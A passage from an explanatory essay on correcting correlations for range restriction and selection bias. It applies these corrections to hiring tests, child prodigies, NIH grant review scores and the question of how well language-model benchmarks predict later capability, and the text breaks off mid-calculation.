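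The method assumes that selection is related to the later outcome only through the ability that the early test measures. This assumption fails when an employer also hires for diligence, or when a developer releases models partly for qualities that users value but the benchmark doesn't measure. Hunter and colleagues expect their correction to be too small in such cases, though in Le's simulations it came closer to the true correlation than Case 2 did.

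### Weighting candidates by their chance of selection

If strong candidates had a better chance of selection than weak ones, the few weak candidates in the data can stand in for the many that are missing. Suppose that 100 strong candidates each have a 50% chance and 100 weak ones a 5% chance. On average, 50 strong and 5 weak candidates enter the data. Inverse probability weighting gives each of them the weight

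weight = overall selection rate / candidate's own chance of selection

The overall rate is 27.5%, so each strong candidate counts as 0.55 and each weak one as 5.5. Each group now has a total weight of 27.5, which restores their equal shares. The analyst then computes the correlation with weighted averages.

Weighting doesn't require a straight-line relationship between the two scores, because it uses weak candidates' actual outcomes instead of extending a trend from the strong ones. But every candidate must have had some chance of selection. The method therefore can't be used after a hard cutoff, the situation Case 2 was designed for, because candidates below the cutoff have no outcomes to weight. The estimated chances of selection must also account for whatever linked selection to the two scores. If an unrecorded judgement of promise influenced both, weighting on the recorded information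 will not remove the bias.

Unequal weights also reduce precision. In the example, 5 of the 55 selected candidates carry half the weight, so by the usual approximation the weighted sample is only about as precise as a sample of 18 equally weighted candidates.

Bakhos, Elíasdóttir and colleagues, in *Inverse Propensity Weighting for evaluating employee assessments*, compared the method with the older corrections in simulated hiring data. In one scenario, test scores were unrelated to performance within a large cluster of poorly qualified candidates, few of whom were hired. The correlation was therefore about 0.12 higher on average among employees than among all candidates in the largest data sets. The Case 2 correction increased this error to 0.14, while the best weighting method reduced it to less than 0.01.

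A population of language models can have the same structure. If most weak models score at chance on both tests, their scores on the two tests are unrelated, and a correction that raises the correlation measured among strong models makes it less accurate.

The basic weights did badly, with errors of 0.10 to 0.16 in the largest data sets. A version that caps very large weights and rescales the rest to average 1 did better. Bakhos and colleagues, who work in hiring research at Amazon, simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 candidates and gave the method the true chances of selection plus some noise. An analyst of AI models has far fewer candidates and would have to estimate those chances.

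A related approach, which Dunbar and Linn attribute to the economist James Heckman, also uses records of the rejected candidates. The analyst models who gets selected, uses that model to estimate how much selection has raised the average outcome at each early score, and includes that estimate in the forecasting equation. This can correct the slope as well as the correlation, but it relies on assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

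The table brings the methods together.

| Selection acted on | What the analyst must know | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Early score | SD of early scores in the full population | Case 2 |
| Later outcome | SD of early scores in the full population, and the sign of the correlation | Case 1 |
| One recorded third measure | Its SD in the full population, and its relation to both scores | Case 3 |
| Several recorded measures | Their SDs and correlations in the full population | Pearson-Lawley |
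| An unrecorded judgement, related to the outcome only through the ability tested | SD and reliability of early scores in the full population | Hunter, Schmidt and Le |
| Chance, with known odds that are never zero | Each selected candidate's odds | Inverse probability weighting |

### Tests against unselected data

All these formulas are correct if their assumptions hold. Checking the assumptions requires outcomes for everyone in a group, including those who were not selected, and such data are rare.

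In 1943, the US Army Air Forces sent an experimental group, initially about 1,300 men, into pilot training. DuBois records three reasons for creating the group: results from real men would persuade laymen better than calculations, the statisticians wanted to check the assumptions behind their corrections, and they had not fully worked out how to correct for several stages of selection.

Thorndike's correlations of 0.64 for all 1,036 men analysed and 0.18 for the 136 who met the late-war standards allow a rough test of Case 2. If those standards had amounted to keeping the top 13% on the aptitude composite, u would be 0.43 and the corrected correlation would be 0.39, which is closer to 0.64 than 0.18 is but still well below it. Applied in the other direction, the formula predicts a drop from 0.64 to 0.34 among the qualified men. The actual drop, to 0.18, was about one and a half times as large.

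This could be due to chance, because there were only 136 men. After correction, the 95% interval around 0.18 runs from 0.03 to 0.64, with the true value at its very edge. Treating the standards as a single cut also oversimplifies the selection, because the men had to pass the qualifying examination too. The experiment supports the direction of the correction but is too small to confirm its size.

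The corrected correlation can also be too low when the outcome is pass-or-fail. For trainee pilots, who either graduated or did not, the statisticians used a type of correlation that treats passing as crossing a threshold on an unobserved scale of skill. Thorndike reports a check of this method on artificial data in which the true correlation was 0.50. In the most extreme case, with 60% of candidates rejected and a graduation rate of 90% in the full population, the corrected value was about 0.40, a fifth too low. A study of whether early scores predict which models a developer will deploy could underestimate the correlation in the same way.

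The Air Forces also compared Case 2 with a method that estimates the line directly from the pass rates at each aptitude score. Over 20 classes with about 137,000 trainee pilots, the median correlation was 0.41 before correction, 0.52 after Case 2 and 0.50 with the other method. The similar results are limited evidence that the correction is accurate, because both methods extend the same line to men who never entered training. They would agree even if the actual relationship bent below the cutoff.

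A Navy study that Dunbar and Linn describe avoided this weakness by starting with everyone who had completed courses at seven technical schools and then discarding the lower scorers. Correcting the correlations generally brought them closer to the full-group values, and corrections that used several tests came closer than those that used one. But many corrected correlations were too high, possibly because the outcome was the number of days a student took to finish, which need not follow a bell curve.

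The least favourable test of these corrections is *Have Standard Formulas Correcting Correlations for Range Restriction Been Adequately Tested?* (Johnson, Deary and Bouchard, 2018). It used a representative sample of 1,208 children from the Scottish Mental Survey of 1947, some of whom survived and agreed to take part in research again at age 77. Johnson and colleagues calculated correlations between childhood measures in this subgroup, corrected them, and compared the results with the full-sample correlations. Neither the direct nor the indirect correction reproduced the full-sample correlations well, and Johnson and colleagues attributed this to small departures from a normal distribution.

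The Scottish participants selected themselves through health, survival and interest rather than through a cutoff. This is closer to how models enter a public database than the Navy's artificial cuts are. Corrections therefore seem more trustworthy when the analyst knows the selection rule than when many unrecorded factors affected who stayed.

### The dispute over hiring tests

Corrections can change a practical conclusion. Hunter and colleagues applied their method to 425 studies of how well an American government test of mental ability predicted supervisors' ratings of workers. The average correlation was 0.26 before correction. An earlier analysis, which corrected for noise in the ratings and used Case 2 for range restriction, had produced 0.54, and the new method produced 0.66. More than half of the final figure comes from corrections, and much of it depends on an average SD ratio of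 0.67.

In all 425 studies, employers gave the test to people who already worked for them. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that such studies usually involve little range restriction, because nobody had used the test for hiring. They thought reviewers had over-corrected by applying SD ratios from other kinds of study. They put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.31, compared with 0.51 in an influential earlier review. Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that range restriction in studies of existing employees can be substantial, and that leaving it uncorrected makes the tests look less predictive than they are.

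Hunter and colleagues calculated how closely employers' judgements of suitability would have to follow mental ability to produce the narrowing in their data. If employers hired one applicant in ten, judgements and ability would have to correlate at 0.91, which is hard to believe when the judgements are based on interviews and references. If they correlated at 0.5, the SD ratio would be 0.91 and the same observed correlation of 0.26 would correct to about 0.43, not 0.66.

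This favours Sackett and colleagues, but not decisively. The spread among employees could be small even if employers judged ability poorly, because people choose jobs that suit them and those who struggle tend to leave. Settling the matter would require measuring the spread among actual applicants for the same jobs, which better formulas cannot replace.

### Choosing the population of models

For language models, too, the answer depends on where the unrestricted SD comes from. Suppose that 15 frontier models have benchmark scores with an SD of 5 points, and that these scores correlate 0.29 with later usefulness. Case 2 gives a different result for each choice of population:

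| Population | SD of benchmark scores | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models only | 5 points | 0.29 |
| All models that large developers released that year | 10 points | 0.52 |
| Every model in a public database | 20 points | 0.77 |

The right population is the candidates that someone would use the early test to sort. The analyst should state what decision the test would inform before looking up the SD, because choosing the population afterwards could produce almost any result.

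A developer deciding whether to keep a small-scale test as a first screen should use the spread of early scores among all the options screened, including the rejected ones. The developer has those scores on record, and Case 2 assumes selection on them. A customer choosing among ten strong models needs no correction, because those ten are the population. A forecaster who will apply a benchmark to next year's frontier releases should use the spread among frontier releases, which may be no wider than the spread in the sample.

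"All language models" is seldom a sensible reference population. Its SD depends on how many small and obsolete models a database lists, and adding a hundred of them would raise the corrected correlation even if the test stayed the same. A population that spans several years also mixes ability with release date. Early scores and later outcomes both rise from year to year, so much of a high correlation across years could exist only because newer models are better.

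Sometimes no population is a suitable reference for the correction. If developers tested many versions in private and published only the best, outsiders don't know the spread of the rest. If models entered a data set for several unrelated reasons, as in Epoch AI's list of notable models, no single formula describes the selection. And if most of the missing models would have scored at chance, the linear relationship that the formulas extrapolate does not hold for them. In these cases the analyst should report the uncorrected correlation with its interval, the SD of early scores in the group, and how the models entered the data. Readers can then try a range of SD ratios, which is more honest than giving them one corrected figure based on a guess.

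## Judging claims that early performance does not predict later success

Two disputes depend on how candidates entered the data: whether outstanding children become outstanding adults, and whether reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can pick the most productive research projects. In both, researchers with large datasets concluded that among the best candidates, early scores predict little about later success or even correlate negatively with it. Critics replied that selection could produce the same results.

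### Child prodigies and world-class adults

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 adults who had reached the top of sport, science, chess, music or other professions. They conclude that top young performers and top adult performers are about 90% different people. The very best adults had performed worse when young than those who ended up just below them. Starting young and practising one discipline intensively were associated with success among juniors but with lower success at the very top.

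These claims draw on both prospective studies, which start with young people and follow them forward, and retrospective studies, which start with adults and look back at their records.

| Claim | Main data | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Top young and top adult performers are mostly different people | Athletes, chess players, students, high earners | Both |
| The very best adults had done worse when young | 928 athletes, 1,925 scientists, 24 chess players | Retrospective |
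| Opposite habits predict junior and adult success | Mostly athletes, with some scientists, composers and chess players | Juniors compared with juniors, and adults' earlier records |

Güllich and colleagues offer three explanations. People who try several disciplines may be more likely to find the one that suits them. Varied practice may make them better learners. They may also be less likely to get injured, burn out or get stuck in something they no longer enjoy.

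The best evidence for their view is that the pattern recurs in very different fields. World-class athletes had practised other sports more than national-class athletes had. Nobel laureates had worked more outside their own discipline than winners of national awards. Operas did better when their composers had written more works across all genres but fewer in the same one. The effects of varied practice ranged from 0.39 to 0.58 SDs. With a difference of 0.5 SDs, there is about a 64% chance that a random world-class performer had more varied practice than a random performer from the level below.

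### How much overlap to expect

The 90% figure combines two others. Of the teenagers who competed at international junior championships, 82% did not reach the same level as adults. Of the adults who did reach it, 72% had not competed internationally as juniors. Güllich and colleagues count the people in both groups as a share of everyone in either. This makes even a large overlap look small. If half of each group also belonged to the other, the two groups would count as 67% different.

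They also report that international juniors had 49 times the odds of other athletes of reaching international senior championships. All these figures fit a rounded example in which 100 of 10,000 young athletes reach the international junior level. Of those 100, 18 later reach the international senior level, as do about 44 of the other 9,900. So 44 of the 62 successful adults, or 71%, were not top juniors, and by Güllich and colleagues' measure the top juniors and the successful adults are 87.5% different groups. Yet a top junior has an 18% chance of success, compared with about 0.4% for anyone else.

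The computer scientist Alex Dimakis, in a post quoted on bubbles.town, says the paper commits a base-rate fallacy by neglecting how much ordinary young performers outnumber top ones. Güllich and colleagues explain this difference themselves and say that their results do not conflict with top juniors' better odds of later success. People still dispute whether "largely discrete populations" fairly describes the overlap, and what follows from it for selecting young people.

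If both measures follow bell curves, the rounded figures for athletes correspond to a correlation of about 0.67, which is higher than the 0.6 in the recurring example. The next table shows the overlap to expect from a correlation of 0.7 for top groups of different sizes.

| Group that counts as the top | Share of the early top group also in the later one | Their chance compared with an average candidate's | Share of the two groups that is "different" |
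|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 47% | 5 times | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 27% | 27 times | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 160 times | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | about 1,000 times | 95% |

In a population of a million, the last row means that 100 people are at the top early, 100 are at the top later, and about 10 are in both groups. The correlation is the same in every row, so we can infer little about it from knowing that two elites are 90% different unless we also know how large the elites are.

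The measure is even harder to interpret when the groups differ in size. Güllich and colleagues report that children in the top 1% of cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% of earnings are 99% different people. The second group is five times as large as the first, so the figure would have been at least 80% even if every one of those children had become a top earner.

Base rates therefore explain the small overlap without a special theory of how talent develops. They also weaken the paper's advice that early top performance is not a sensible criterion for admission to elite programmes. In the example with 10,000 athletes, an academy with 100 places would get 18 future internationals by admitting the top juniors, and on average fewer than one by picking 100 of the rest at random. It would miss 44 others, but it could admit them only if it had some way to recognise them.

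Güllich and colleagues suggest looking for young people with above-average but not top performance who have practised several disciplines. This may be a better rule than picking top juniors, but records of successful adults cannot show whether it is, because they leave out everyone who had the same profile at 14 and did not succeed. Researchers would have to find such children, follow them into adulthood, and compare their success rate with the 18% for top juniors.

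### The negative link among the best adults

The small overlap is compatible with a strong positive correlation, but the second claim is that early and adult performance are negatively correlated among the best adults. Dimakis attributes the negative correlation to Berkson's paradox, in which selecting on two measures together can reverse the correlation between them. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes the same criticism from Michel Nivard, who argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population and that restricting the data to elites makes the correlation negative.

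In a Hacker News thread that colincooke opened on the paper, one commenter raised the serious objection that the paradox requires selection on both measures, whereas the researchers seemed to have selected people on adult performance alone. Another replied that the sample appeared to include anyone who had been elite as a child, as an adult or both. That reply does not fit the evidence for the negative link, which comes entirely from comparisons between groups of adults.

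In the simplest model, the reply is right. If early and adult performance are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, the average standardized early score of adults at any level is 0.7 times their standardized adult score, so the very best adults should have been better when young, on average, than the next best. Keeping only the top 1 in 10,000 adults lowers the correlation to 0.22, which is still positive.

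Güllich and colleagues make a similar defense, rejecting range restriction and regression toward the mean as explanations because neither fits a negative association. This argument holds against range restriction on a single score but not against selection on a combination of scores, which their main text does not discuss.

Such selection could have happened indirectly. The comparison group for the Nobel laureates is 1,595 nominees who did not win, and the measure of early performance is citation ranking over the preceding 28 years. Nominators know a scientist's record, so a scientist with a modest one probably needs an outstanding discovery to be nominated, and such a discovery also makes the prize more likely. In sport, early success brings coaching and squad places that may keep a mediocre adult at national level, while a late developer without that support has to be better to get there.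 Both explanations are plausible, but neither has direct evidence.

Chance could also explain the chess result. The 15 players who had ranked in the world's top three averaged 48 Elo points (the standard chess rating) higher at their peak than the nine who had ranked fourth to tenth, but 62 points lower at age 14. If ratings at 14 had a standard deviation of 100 points among these players, the standard error of the difference would be 42 points, and a gap of 62 would not be significant. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the results on athletes and scientists, because those groups are large.

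Even a real negative link among top adults would not mean that early stars have worse prospects. Suppose 1,000 early stars and 100,000 other young athletes have the following careers.

| | Early stars | Others | Share who were early stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Reach national class and no higher | 30 | 200 | 13% |
| Reach world class | 10 | 100 | 9% |

In this example, world-class adults are less likely than national-class adults to have been early stars. But an early star has a 1% chance of reaching world class, ten times anyone else's chance. Early stardom and adult level are negatively linked among these adults because early stars are 15 times as likely as others to reach national class and stop there. An academy choosing among teenagers needs the first two columns, while the last column is useful for describing champions' early careers.

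*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on expertise research, supports the critics' general point. It uses simulations and longitudinal data on chess players and athletes to show that selection alone can weaken or reverse predictors among elites. The effect depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. Selection is therefore a credible explanation for the negative link in the data that Güllich and colleagues reviewed, but the simulations cannot establish that selection caused it.

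### Opposite predictors at the two stages

Base rates cannot explain why intensive practice in one discipline is associated with greater success among juniors but less success among top adults. Selection on adult performance alone would not reverse the relation either. The relation could reverse if reaching elite sport depends on a different mix of qualities than winning there does.

Suppose that talent and practice are unrelated among young athletes, and that elite sport admits the top 10% on an equally weighted sum of the two. Among those admitted, talent and practice become negatively correlated (−0.71), as test scores and research experience do in Small's simulations. If practice counts half as much as talent for later performance, its correlation with later performance is 0.45 among all young athletes but −0.29 among those admitted. More practice would help every athlete, yet the best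 of those admitted have practised less on average than the others.

The reversal disappears if practice counts for more than 71% as much as talent later on. To decide whether selection explains the finding, researchers would therefore need to know how much talent and practice each matter at entry to elite sport and at the top. They cannot learn this from the comparisons between world-class and national-class athletes.

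| Finding | Base rates | Selection on adult performance alone | Selection that also depends on early performance or practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% different people | Sufficient explanation | Not needed | Not needed |
| Negative link among the best adults | No explanation | Weakens the link but does not reverse it | Possible explanation |
| Opposite predictors at the two stages | No explanation | Weakens the relation but does not reverse it | Possible explanation |

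Güllich and colleagues' explanation, that varied practice helps, also fits the last row, and they have found the pattern in several fields. But Fortune (2026) reports that they acknowledge the limits of their method, since nobody can assign children to careers at random. A stronger test would follow everyone who takes up a sport, including those who quit, and compare young people with similar early results but different amounts of practice in other sports.

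### Peer review at the NIH

The NIH dispute is about the scores that experts give to research proposals. The early score is a percentile, and lower is better. At the 10th percentile, 10% of applications scored as well or better. The later outcome is the number of papers a funded project produces or the number of citations those papers receive.

Li and Agha (2015) analysed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and found that grants with better percentile scores were consistently more productive. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of those grants scored worse than the 40th percentile and would no longer be competitive. In recent years NIH institutes had seldom funded grants that scored worse than the 20th percentile, and some had stopped near the 10th. Fang and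 colleagues therefore reanalysed only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better.

Among these grants, the percentile accounted for 0.78% of the variation in productivity, a correlation of about 0.09 (ignoring the sign, since low percentiles are better). A randomly chosen grant with above-median citations has a better percentile than one with below-median citations about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could simply identify the top 20% of applications and let a lottery, or the NIH's priorities, decide among them.

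The scores look more useful judged by the slope than by the correlation. Each one-point improvement in percentile was associated with 0.132 more publications and 9.6 more citations, so the fitted line predicts about 2.5 more publications and 180 more citations for a grant at the 1st percentile than for one at the 20th. The median grant produced 6 publications and about 128 citations. The correlation is tiny because productivity varies enormously among grants with the same percentile.

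Choosing the better-scoring half of these applications instead of a random half would improve the average percentile by about 5 points, which corresponds on the fitted line to 0.7 more publications and 48 more citations per grant. Whether that gain justifies ranking the applications depends on the cost of review and the value of a citation, neither of which can be determined from a low r².

These gains may partly reflect when the grants were awarded. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, and newer grants tend to have better percentiles because the NIH became more selective. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better had significantly more citations than the rest, but there was no such difference further down. A lottery that exempted those top grants would probably lose less than the straight line implies.

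### Could funded grants show that reviewers are right?

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that no study of funded grants is a valid test of peer review. Both worked at the NIH centre that manages most of the reviews, so they had a stake in the answer, but they also had records of rejected applications. They analysed 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008, of which the NIH funded 17.4%. Of the funded applications, 97% were at the 30th percentile or better. They compare the resulting range restriction to that of Thorndike's pilots.

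The percentile was not the only basis for selection.

| Percentile | Share of applications funded |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 10 | about 95% |
| 10.1 to 15 | 86% |
| 15.1 to 20 | 57% |
| 25.1 to 30 | about 17% |
| 35.1 to 40 | about 3% |

About 15% of the funded applications would not have been funded if the NIH had strictly followed percentile order. Lindner and Nakamura explain that staff at the funding institutes look for proposals that stand out among those with similar scores, and negotiate with applicants to fix the problems that reviewers found. If the staff judge well, funded projects with poor percentiles are better than their scores suggest, which makes the slope among funded grants too flat. Applications with worse percentiles also had their budgets and durations cut more, which could lower their output and make the slope steeper.

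Both distortions matter more for Li and Agha's data, which include many grants beyond the 40th percentile, than for Fang and colleagues' data. If funding rates in other years resembled those of 2007 and 2008, the NIH funded nearly every application in the top 10 percentiles. In that case, the staff's choices can hardly explain why percentiles from 3 to 10 were such poor predictors of which grants would be productive.

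Lindner and Nakamura also reject citations as a measure of scientific impact, partly because scientists tend to cite papers that support their own arguments. This is a stronger objection to Fang and colleagues' conclusion than range restriction is. Reviewers might be good at recognising important work that attracts few citations, but nobody can claim that they are until someone measures importance in another way.

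Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the ability to tell good applications from poor ones with the ability to rank the best. Reviewers may have the first ability without the second. Li and Agha's result supports the first, and Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers have it to some degree over the full range of percentiles. A correlation of 0.09 within the top fifth is compatible with this, since correcting for selection on the early score (Case 2) would raise it to about 0.4 across all applications.

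That figure shows only what is possible. Over the full range, the slope would imply a difference of 13 publications between the best and worst applications, more than twice the median, so the relationship is probably not linear throughout. Nobody has outcomes for the rejected applications. Lindner and Nakamura say that a proper test would require the NIH to fund projects selected at random from across the full range.

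The evidence that review scores can rank the best applications is poor, even after considering range restriction. An institute that can fund only half of the top 20% has to choose within exactly the group that Fang and colleagues studied, so correcting their result to a wider population would not be relevant to its choice. On their slope, an application at the 8th percentile would produce on average half a publication more than one at the 12th, and an institute choosing between the two would do little better than chance. Better evidence for the ranking would have to come from better measures of scientific value or more reliable scores.

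### Questions to put to such a study

Anyone who reads that early performance does not predict later success, whether of children, grants or models, can ask:

1. Did the researchers start with early scores or with later successes? Looking back from success gives the share of winners who started well. It does not give the chance that a good starter will win.
2. How large are the top groups compared with the whole population? Before treating a small overlap as surprising, work out the overlap that a strong correlation would produce.
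3. Could early performance have helped candidates enter the data by some route other than better later performance? If so, a negative correlation may be a product of selection.
4. Whom did the researchers compare with the winners? A trait that distinguishes winners from runners-up need not distinguish either group from everyone else.
5. Did the early score change how people treated the candidates? Extra coaching or money for high scorers makes a score look more predictive, and extra help for low scorers makes it look less so.
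6. How much does the outcome rise per unit of early score? A tiny correlation can accompany a difference that is worth having when someone makes thousands of choices.
7. Will the score serve to exclude weak candidates or to choose among strong ones? Evidence about one use may be nearly irrelevant to the other.

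## Checking whether early scores still separate strong models

A benchmark, like an NIH review score, may separate strong candidates from weak ones but be unable to rank the strong ones. Analysts with scores for many models can check this by computing the correlation between early scores and later capability across all the models, then again within narrower bands of early scores.

### Computing the correlation in bands

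The check has four steps:

1. Compute the correlation, the slope and the SD of the early score over all the models.
2. Divide the models into bands by release date, size or early score, and repeat the calculation in each band.
3. Beside each correlation, report the number of models, the SD of their early scores, and the SD between repeats of the test.
4. Compare each band's correlation with the one that a narrower range alone would produce.

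The last step uses the Case 2 correction in reverse. With r for the correlation over all models and u for the band's SD ratio,

expected r in the band = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

In the running example, r is 0.6, so a band with half the full SD should have a correlation of about 0.35. If the analyst finds roughly that, the narrower range explains the drop. The formula is exact for bands defined by early score but only a guide for bands defined by release date or size, because the slope may differ between those bands.

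Bands should not be based on the average of the two scores being compared, because selecting on that average pushes the correlation between them downward (Berkson's paradox). In the running example, the two scores have a correlation of about −0.95 among the middle 11% of candidates by total score.

### Models from different years

Epoch AI publishes rank correlations between the benchmarks in its database. A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the models, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. The median is 0.73 over all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI's description of its method swaps the last two figures, probably by mistake, since Epoch AI also says that correlations across categories are "nearly as high" as those within them.

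Some of these correlations are very uncertain because Epoch AI required only five models in common. With five models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.43 to 0.98.

The range of release dates is a bigger problem for anyone comparing current models. Epoch AI warns that almost any benchmark will put models released far apart in a similar order. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Its data on Fiction.liveBench include only models released since December 2024, and rankings may differ more from test to test when release dates are that close.

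To see how much release dates can affect the correlation between two benchmarks, suppose average scores on both rise by 10 points a year, and models released in the same year have an SD of 5 points on each. The table shows the overall correlation for different numbers of years and different correlations among models from the same year.

| Years of models included | SD of scores | Correlation if it is 0.3 within each year | Correlation if it is 0 within each year |
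|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 17.8 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Two tests whose scores are unrelated among models of the same age would reach Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 with only three years of data. Epoch AI's benchmarks are probably related among models of the same age, but the median doesn't establish this. A customer choosing among this year's models needs to know the correlation among those models.

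### Models close in rank

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that agreement between benchmarks depends on the choice of models. It covers more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models, with results up to January 2024. It measures agreement by Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the benchmarks agree on 75% of pairs.

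A small group of top models could show low agreement just because it is small. Perlitz and colleagues therefore compared groups of equal size, some drawn at random and others made up of models adjacent in rank. The adjacent models had lower agreement, and the difference was larger in smaller groups. Since each comparison used groups of the same size, the difference must come from how close the models were. A narrow range increases the effect of noise, because a small error is enough to swap two models with nearly equal scores.

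Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole spectrum, to make the result more stable. With few models, the standard deviation of tau across random groups came close to 0.25, and the agreement between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.99. But a wide sample also gives higher agreement than a customer choosing among the best models should expect. They therefore also recommend reporting agreement separately for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models, and note that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three.

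They also advise against a fixed threshold for "high" agreement, such as 0.8, and recommend comparing a benchmark with others tested against the same reference. For strong models, that comparison has to include only models within the band. A correlation of 0.4 among ten neighbouring models may be good if other benchmarks reach only 0.3 on the same models.

A more direct measure of the role of noise is how far apart two models must be before a test can rank them reliably. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) measures this for small subsets of benchmarks, usually requiring a subset to agree with the full benchmark on which model is better about 80% of the time. For two models near 70% accuracy whose errors are unrelated, this requires a gap of about 8 points with 50 random questions and 2.4 points with 500. Unlike a correlation, this threshold doesn't depend on which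 other models are in the data. If the strong models in a band are typically 2 points apart, a 50-question test cannot rank them reliably, however well it correlates with the full benchmark over all models.

Two tests can also rank the same models differently because they score results differently. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared GSO and SWE-fficiency, two tests of how well agents speed up software, using the eight submissions that appeared on both. The official rankings ordered 9 of the 28 pairs of submissions differently and had a rank correlation of 0.45. GSO counts the tasks on which a submission reaches a reference level, while SWE-fficiency uses a harmonic mean, which gives poor results more weight. Rescoring the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule reduced the number of pairs ordered differently to 6 and raised the correlation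 to 0.76.

With eight submissions, both correlations are very imprecise. But the rescoring used the same results from the same submissions, so a new range or new noise cannot explain the change. Using the harmonic rule for both tests made the agreement worse, so a shared scoring rule does not always help.

### A correlation that changes sign

Choosing a different set of models can reverse a correlation as well as weaken it. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which has scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. Over all the models, the rank correlation between MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a reasoning test, was about +0.5. It was −0.64 among the 188 models with public scores for each part of the benchmarks, a subset that over-represents well-known models. All 15 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively over the full leaderboard, but six of them correlated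 negatively in the subset.

The correlations between other pairs of tests hardly changed. BBH, a reasoning test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, had a correlation of 0.96 overall and at least 0.88 in each of seven subgroups, including models with at least 30 billion parameters. We would expect this if the two tests measure almost the same thing with little noise, because halving the range would only reduce a correlation of 0.96 to about 0.86.

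The introduction to *BenchScope* attributes the reversal for MATH and MuSR to model size. Its own results don't support this:

| Models | Correlation of MATH and MuSR | After controlling for size |
|---|---|---|
| Full leaderboard | about +0.5 | +0.32 |
| Subset of 188 | −0.64 | −0.63 |

Controlling for size means comparing models as if they all had the same number of parameters. If size explained the reversal, the two groups should have similar correlations after this adjustment, but the negative correlation in the subset barely changes. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that the way the subset was selected, or differences in training, may also contribute.

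A narrower range is an unlikely explanation too. Selecting models on either score alone would move a correlation of +0.5 closer to zero without making it negative. Selecting the 188 models with the highest totals on the two tests would make it negative, but only about −0.44 if the scores are normally distributed, and the 95% interval for the observed correlation is −0.71 to −0.54. A group of models with similar totals could have a correlation that low, but these 188 were included because their detailed scores were public.

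Differences in how developers trained the models remain a plausible explanation. Some may have concentrated on mathematics at the expense of the skills that MuSR tests. There could also be an unrecognised problem in how the subset was put together. Only training experiments could show that improving one skill makes the other worse.

The negative correlation still matters to someone choosing among those 188 models. Sha and Zhao prove that if two scores have a correlation of r, no weighted average of them can correlate above √((1 + r) / 2) with both. That limit is 0.87 for the full leaderboard but only 0.42 for the subset. A customer who ranks the well-known models by average score will therefore learn little about at least one of the two skills, and would learn more from the separate scores.

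Sha and Zhao also tested whether benchmarks overlap more among strong models. They sorted the full leaderboard by average score and, for successive windows of 500 models, calculated how many independent measurements the six scores amount to. This number, called effective dimensionality, fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They conclude that scores become more positively correlated as models improve, and that the strongest models differ more because their developers train them in different ways.

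Sorting by average score, however, selects models on the sum of their scores. Each window holds about 11% of the models, the same share as the band in the running example that had a correlation of −0.95. Among models with almost the same average, the scores cannot all be positively correlated, because a higher score on one benchmark must be offset by lower scores on others. Low effective dimensionality could therefore come from either agreement or a strong trade-off between benchmarks, and the measure does not distinguish them. The effect also varies between windows, because 500 models in a crowded part of the leaderboard have more similar averages than 500 at the sparse top. Sha and Zhao gave the benchmarks equal spread within each window, but this problem remains unless the models are sorted by something other than average score, such as release date or size.

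### Predicting the scores of better models

An early score can rank strong models correctly but give a biased forecast of how well they will do. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tests 11 ways of estimating a model's score on a full benchmark from its answers to at most 50 questions. It uses 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. Most of the methods use older models' results to estimate how performance on a few questions relates to the full score, then apply that relation to a new model.

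Forecasting worked well when the old and new models were drawn at random from the same group. The simplest learning method picks questions at random and fits a regression, which combines several early scores into a forecast. Its average error was 37% smaller than that of simply averaging the scores on the same number of random questions. Choosing the questions cleverly instead of at random improved the forecasts only a little.

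Zhang and colleagues then used the weaker models to predict the stronger ones, as someone evaluating a new frontier model has to do. Most of the methods no longer beat the plain average. Their accuracy depended on how often the new model and the old ones got the same questions right and wrong.

A simplified example shows how learning from weaker models can go wrong. Suppose the old models average 65% on the full benchmark, with an SD of 8 points. Scores on 50 random questions add noise with an SD of about 7 points, so the slope of full score on 50-question score is

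8² / (8² + 6.75²) = 0.58

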